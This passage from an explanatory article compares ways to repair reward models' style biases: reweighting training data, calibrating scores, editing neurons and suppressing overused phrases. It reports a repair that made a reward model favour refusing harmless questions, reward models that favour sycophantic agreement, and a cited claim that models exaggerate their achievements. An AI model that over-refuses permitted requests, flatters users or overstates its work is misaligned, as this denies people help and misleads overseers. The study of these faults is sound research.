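1. Make 400 copies of the trained model with small random changes to their parameters, staying close to the original.
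2. Measure each copy's loss, a number that rises as its scores get worse, on every training pair and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons.
3. Find out which pairs matter for which comparisons. If the copies that do well on a certain pair also tend to do well on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should help with them.
4. Set a target for the three benchmark losses. The main one was +2 for easy, −1 for normal and −2 for hard, which asks the model to do worse when style points to the right answer and better when it points to the wrong one.
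5. Weight each pair by how well its effects match the target, and retrain the reward model.

The third step uses a covariance across the copies:

effect of a pair on a benchmark loss = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

Suppose that giving a pair more weight has an effect of +0.3 on the easy loss, 0 on the normal loss and −0.2 on the hard loss. Multiplying these by the target and adding them up gives

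2 × 0.3 + (−1) × 0 + (−2) × (−0.2) = 1.0

A pair with the opposite effects gets −1.0. If each point changes a pair's weight by 0.5, the first pair counts one and a half times in retraining and the second only half. The real calculation also corrects for overlap between the three losses. About 5 per cent of the pairs had negative weights. Wang and colleagues swapped the labels on these, so the retrained model learned to prefer the answer that had originally lost.

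Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points, from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent, and accuracy on the easy ones fell by 14.0, from 87.6 to 73.6. A successful repair should produce this drop, since the old model got many easy comparisons right only because the right answer was also longer or better formatted.

After retraining, accuracy on the normal comparisons fell only from 70.6 to 69.1 per cent. By the same bell-curve estimate as before, the model's style bonus fell from between 0.61 and 0.73 standard deviations to between 0.13 and 0.33, while the right answer's average lead fell only from 0.54 to 0.50. On average, the model lost most of its preference for style and kept nearly all of its ability to recognize a right answer.

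The results behind these averages differ widely between subjects. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points in chat but only 0.3 in code. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, so the gain might be smaller on styles that RM-Bench doesn't include. On RewardBench 2, which they also consulted when choosing their settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

The same weights worked about as well for the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 (gains of 16.0 and 13.6 points on the hard comparisons), but Llama 3.1 8B gained only 2.8 points. If the bias came entirely from the data, we'd expect the reweighted data to help Llama about as much. The base model may therefore affect how a reward model picks up a bias, although Llama's training settings also differed.

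### Why the repaired model started to favour refusals

As a side effect, the repair made the model much less accurate on questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. RM-Bench includes 157 of these questions, and the correct response is to help rather than refuse. On the easy comparisons, accuracy fell by 44.1 points to 52.2 per cent, little better than chance. It also fell by 16.8 points when the two responses had the same style, so the repair had changed how the model scored content as well as style.

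Because every training pair had its own weight, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the data. They found 2,112 pairs, under 3 per cent of the total, in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter had negative weights, so retraining rewarded the refusal in those pairs.

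To check this explanation, the researchers set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained. The loss on the easy comparisons shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the loss on the normal ones from 16.8 to 4.5. There was still an overall gain of 14.6 points on the hard comparisons.

The side effect suggests that length and helpfulness were linked in the training data. A real answer to a harmless question is nearly always longer than a refusal, so a correction aimed at length also taught the model to value help less. But the side effect doesn't suggest that a single preference inside the model was responsible for both, because protecting only a few pairs restored the helpfulness without restoring the preference for style.

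Length accounts for only about 60 per cent of the reduction in weight, since other pairs whose preferred answer was more than twice as long had an average weight of 0.56. The rest has something to do with refusals. Nearly a third of the damage on the easy comparisons remained after the fix. The affected questions test whether a model helps or refuses, so they can't show whether a preference for style is linked to sycophancy or overconfidence.

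Wang and colleagues then set a separate target for each of five kinds of question. This nearly eliminated the side effect, but the gain on the hard comparisons fell to 10.2 points and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points. A developer who checked only RM-Bench would have seen the smaller gain on hard comparisons as the only drawback.

### Correcting the score instead

Patterning takes a lot of computing. Measuring the effects of the pairs took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, and each new target requires retraining the reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects the scores after the reward model has produced them, which takes about 30 seconds on one ordinary processor for 300,000 answers.

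One correction for length bias assumes that a score is the sum of the answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. It estimates the bonus as the typical score of answers of about the same length, using a regression that gives the closest lengths the most weight. Suppose a long answer scores 1.8 and a short one 1.4, while answers of those lengths usually score 1.5 and 0.9. Subtracting the usual scores leaves 0.3 and 0.5, so the short answer now ranks higher.

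Correcting the scores of 33 reward models for length raised their accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points. The average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to about 0.02. A similar correction for headings, lists and bold type raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

The method assumes that length and quality are unrelated, so it can't show whether they are linked. If longer answers really are better on average, it removes reward they should have received. Huang and colleagues offer a setting for such cases that subtracts only part of the estimate.

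They found better evidence by training Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on preferences from two reward models, with and without the correction. Preference training always lowered the assistants' average score on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but the drop was smaller with the corrected reward scores. One Gemma assistant's average fell from 63.7 to 55.3 with the original reward scores and to 58.3 with the corrected ones. Rewarding length therefore seems to have reduced the assistants' abilities somewhat, though the correction recovered only part of the loss.

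### Intervening inside the reward model

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, changed reward models' internal activity while they scored answers. They looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with any of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold type. They fixed each of those neurons at its median value, so it no longer responded to differences between answers. They changed 1.7 per cent of the neurons in the reward model GRM and less than 0.1 per cent in FsfairX. Most of these neurons were in the early layers, where a model processes the surface of a text.

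In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly used sparse autoencoders to compare the reward models' internal features on 500 pairs of answers with and without Markdown formatting. They then switched off the ten features that responded most reliably to the formatting. The table gives the changes in RM-Bench accuracy, in percentage points. The figures for Huang and colleagues' method come from Shinoda and colleagues, who tested it on the same two reward models as their own method.

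| Repair | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Score correction | GRM | −17.2 | −1.3 | +21.3 |
| Score correction | FsfairX | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 |
| Fixed neurons | GRM | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| Fixed neurons | FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| SteerRM | Average of six Llama models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |

Accuracy in the normal column, where the styles match, never changed by more than 1.6 points, even when accuracy on the hard comparisons rose by 30. This held even for FsfairX, whose bias the score correction reversed, leaving it with 80.1 per cent on the hard comparisons and 59.6 on the easy ones. For the kinds of error in RM-Bench, then, a reward model's preference for style seems largely separate from its ability to judge substance. The known exception is the harmless questions that sound alarming.

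Shinoda and colleagues present the small changes on the easy comparisons as an advantage of their method, but the changes are small mostly because the method did little to the bias. They also tested truthfulness by training four assistants with the altered reward models and comparing them with assistants trained with the originals. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose by 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3 points in three cases and fell by 0.3 in the fourth. They take this as a sign that removing style biases makes assistants more truthful. Differences this small could easily be chance, and because the method hardly changed the style bias, the test can't show whether truthfulness depends on that bias.

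A cruder experiment by Sun and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They averaged the difference in internal activity between formatted and plain answers and subtracted that average at each layer they edited. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6 and 59.5 per cent in the six models, close to chance. They conclude that the models' representations of format and content are entangled. That may be true, but the method itself could also have caused the drop, because subtracting the same numbers repeatedly, even from answers with no formatting, could push a model into states it never encountered in training.

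None of these studies measured how often the reward model favored responses that agreed with mistaken users before and after the repair. That measurement would be the most useful addition, because Fein and colleagues' removal of a single direction failed to correct the bias toward agreement.

### Suppressing the habit in the output

A developer can also stop the assistant from writing the tic without changing the reward. The simplest method is an instruction, like the one about goblins in Codex. Instructions are unreliable, though. GPT-4.1 kept using em dashes after Freeburg banned them, and Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) add in *Antislop* that naming a forbidden word can make a model more likely to use it.

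Banning words by their tokens is stricter but does more damage. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", blocking the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it. When Paech and colleagues banned 8,000 words and phrases this way in Gemma 3 12B, its writing score fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

Their own tool, the Antislop sampler, waits until the model has written a whole banned phrase. It then returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and lets the model choose again:

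new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

Here s sets the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestries, and "tapestry" is on the list with s at 0.2. If the word's probability was 0.99, the ban lowers it to 0.0099. That is still about 20 times the probability of the next candidate, "mural", so the sampler still allows "tapestry". In an ordinary story, where other words fit just as well, the same setting usually removes it.

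At full strength, the sampler removed every banned phrase without lowering the writing score. It can also block sentence patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y". But backtracking cut the model's writing speed by 69 per cent with 1,000 banned items and by 96 per cent with 8,000.

Paech and colleagues therefore also trained the suppression into the model. Each training example stops just before a banned phrase. One ends at "Once upon a time, Princess" and trains the model to prefer names like "Nadia" or "Freya" to "Elara", which Gemma's stories used about 85,000 times as often as human writing did. The training removed 83 to 92 per cent of the banned items and left the writing score within about a point of the original. GPT-5 gave the scores, mainly for grammar, coherence and repetition, so they don't establish that people would like the stories better.

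### How suppression can hide the cause

None of these methods changes the reward model. Suppose it slightly favours compliments, and the developer bans "What a thoughtful question!" If the developer later trains the assistant with the same reward model, other compliments, such as "You clearly care about your plants", can still become several times as common. Or the assistant may stop complimenting the user and instead approve of her watering the plants daily, if the reward model favours approval too. In both cases, someone counting only the banned phrase would conclude that the problem was fixed.

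Such replacement appears to happen even without further training. The settings file for Antislop recommends at least two rounds of detection and banning, partly to catch overused phrases that emerge after the first bans. This doesn't prove that a reward caused the replacement, because a model's second choice of phrase may just be another cliché. After its treatment, Gemma's list of most overused words and phrases resembled those of human authors more than any other tested model's did. But the treatment targeted the kind of words and phrases on that list, so the resemblance is little evidence about the model's other habits.

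The goblin case shows that a developer who filters out a strange word could lose evidence of a problem in training. OpenAI points out that a failing test or a sudden change in a training measurement often reveals other faults, but this one was found because people noticed the word. If a filter had been deleting "goblin" from ChatGPT's answers since GPT-5.1, OpenAI might never have examined the Nerdy reward, which could have gone on shaping later models.

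Suppression can also remove information that the reader needs. A ban on "I'm not entirely sure" would make an assistant sound less repetitive, but would also hide some of the assistant's mistakes. Paech and colleagues warn that their tools could also suppress legitimate dialects or help people evade AI detectors.

Suppressing a habit still makes sense in many cases. A novelist who is tired of characters called Elara can't retrain the reward model, and nothing important depends on the name. OpenAI repaired the reward too late to help GPT-5.5, so an instruction was a reasonable stopgap. A tic that comes from badly chosen example answers may not involve a reward.

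Developers can also suppress a tic and keep the evidence it provides about what the model learned. The Antislop sampler leaves the model unchanged and detects each banned phrase before removing it. A developer who logs those detections knows how often the model would have used the phrase and can investigate any sudden increase. Developers who instead train the model to avoid the phrase lose that record unless they keep testing a copy without that training, and outsiders see only the cleaned text with either method.

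### A test for alignment or a cosmetic matter

Whether any of this matters beyond the quality of the prose is disputed. One argument for treating style as a small-scale test of alignment is that style is easy to measure. Researchers can change the style of an answer, keep its substance the same and see whether a repair worked, which is much harder with honesty. In Patterning, for example, the researchers could trace the side effect to particular training pairs.

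Style may also be part of a more general problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay, suggests that current models tend to try to look as if they have done well, sometimes at the expense of other goals. The author calls this idea speculative, and the essay's evidence is about how models behave on difficult tasks. But if the idea is right, headings and a confident tone could be minor results of the same training that leads a model to exaggerate its achievements.

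The other view is that tics are mostly cosmetic. Many people like lists, and OpenAI says a single goblin "could be harmless, even charming". A tic may also persist only because its developer didn't try very hard to remove it. Claude's em dashes almost disappeared between two versions, and Skywork greatly reduced its reward models' reliance on style by collecting better data. Success with style also doesn't show that the same tools will work on harder problems. Wang and colleagues call style bias a relatively simple problem and expect sycophancy to be harder to separate from real quality.

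Style biases are therefore a good test of repair methods. If a method can't remove a preference for bullet points without making a model refuse harmless requests, it isn't ready to be used on sycophancy. But a lack of style bias is weak evidence that a model is aligned, because a reward model can show little style bias and still have serious faults. Skywork's V2 Llama model, for example, favors responses that agree with mistaken users.
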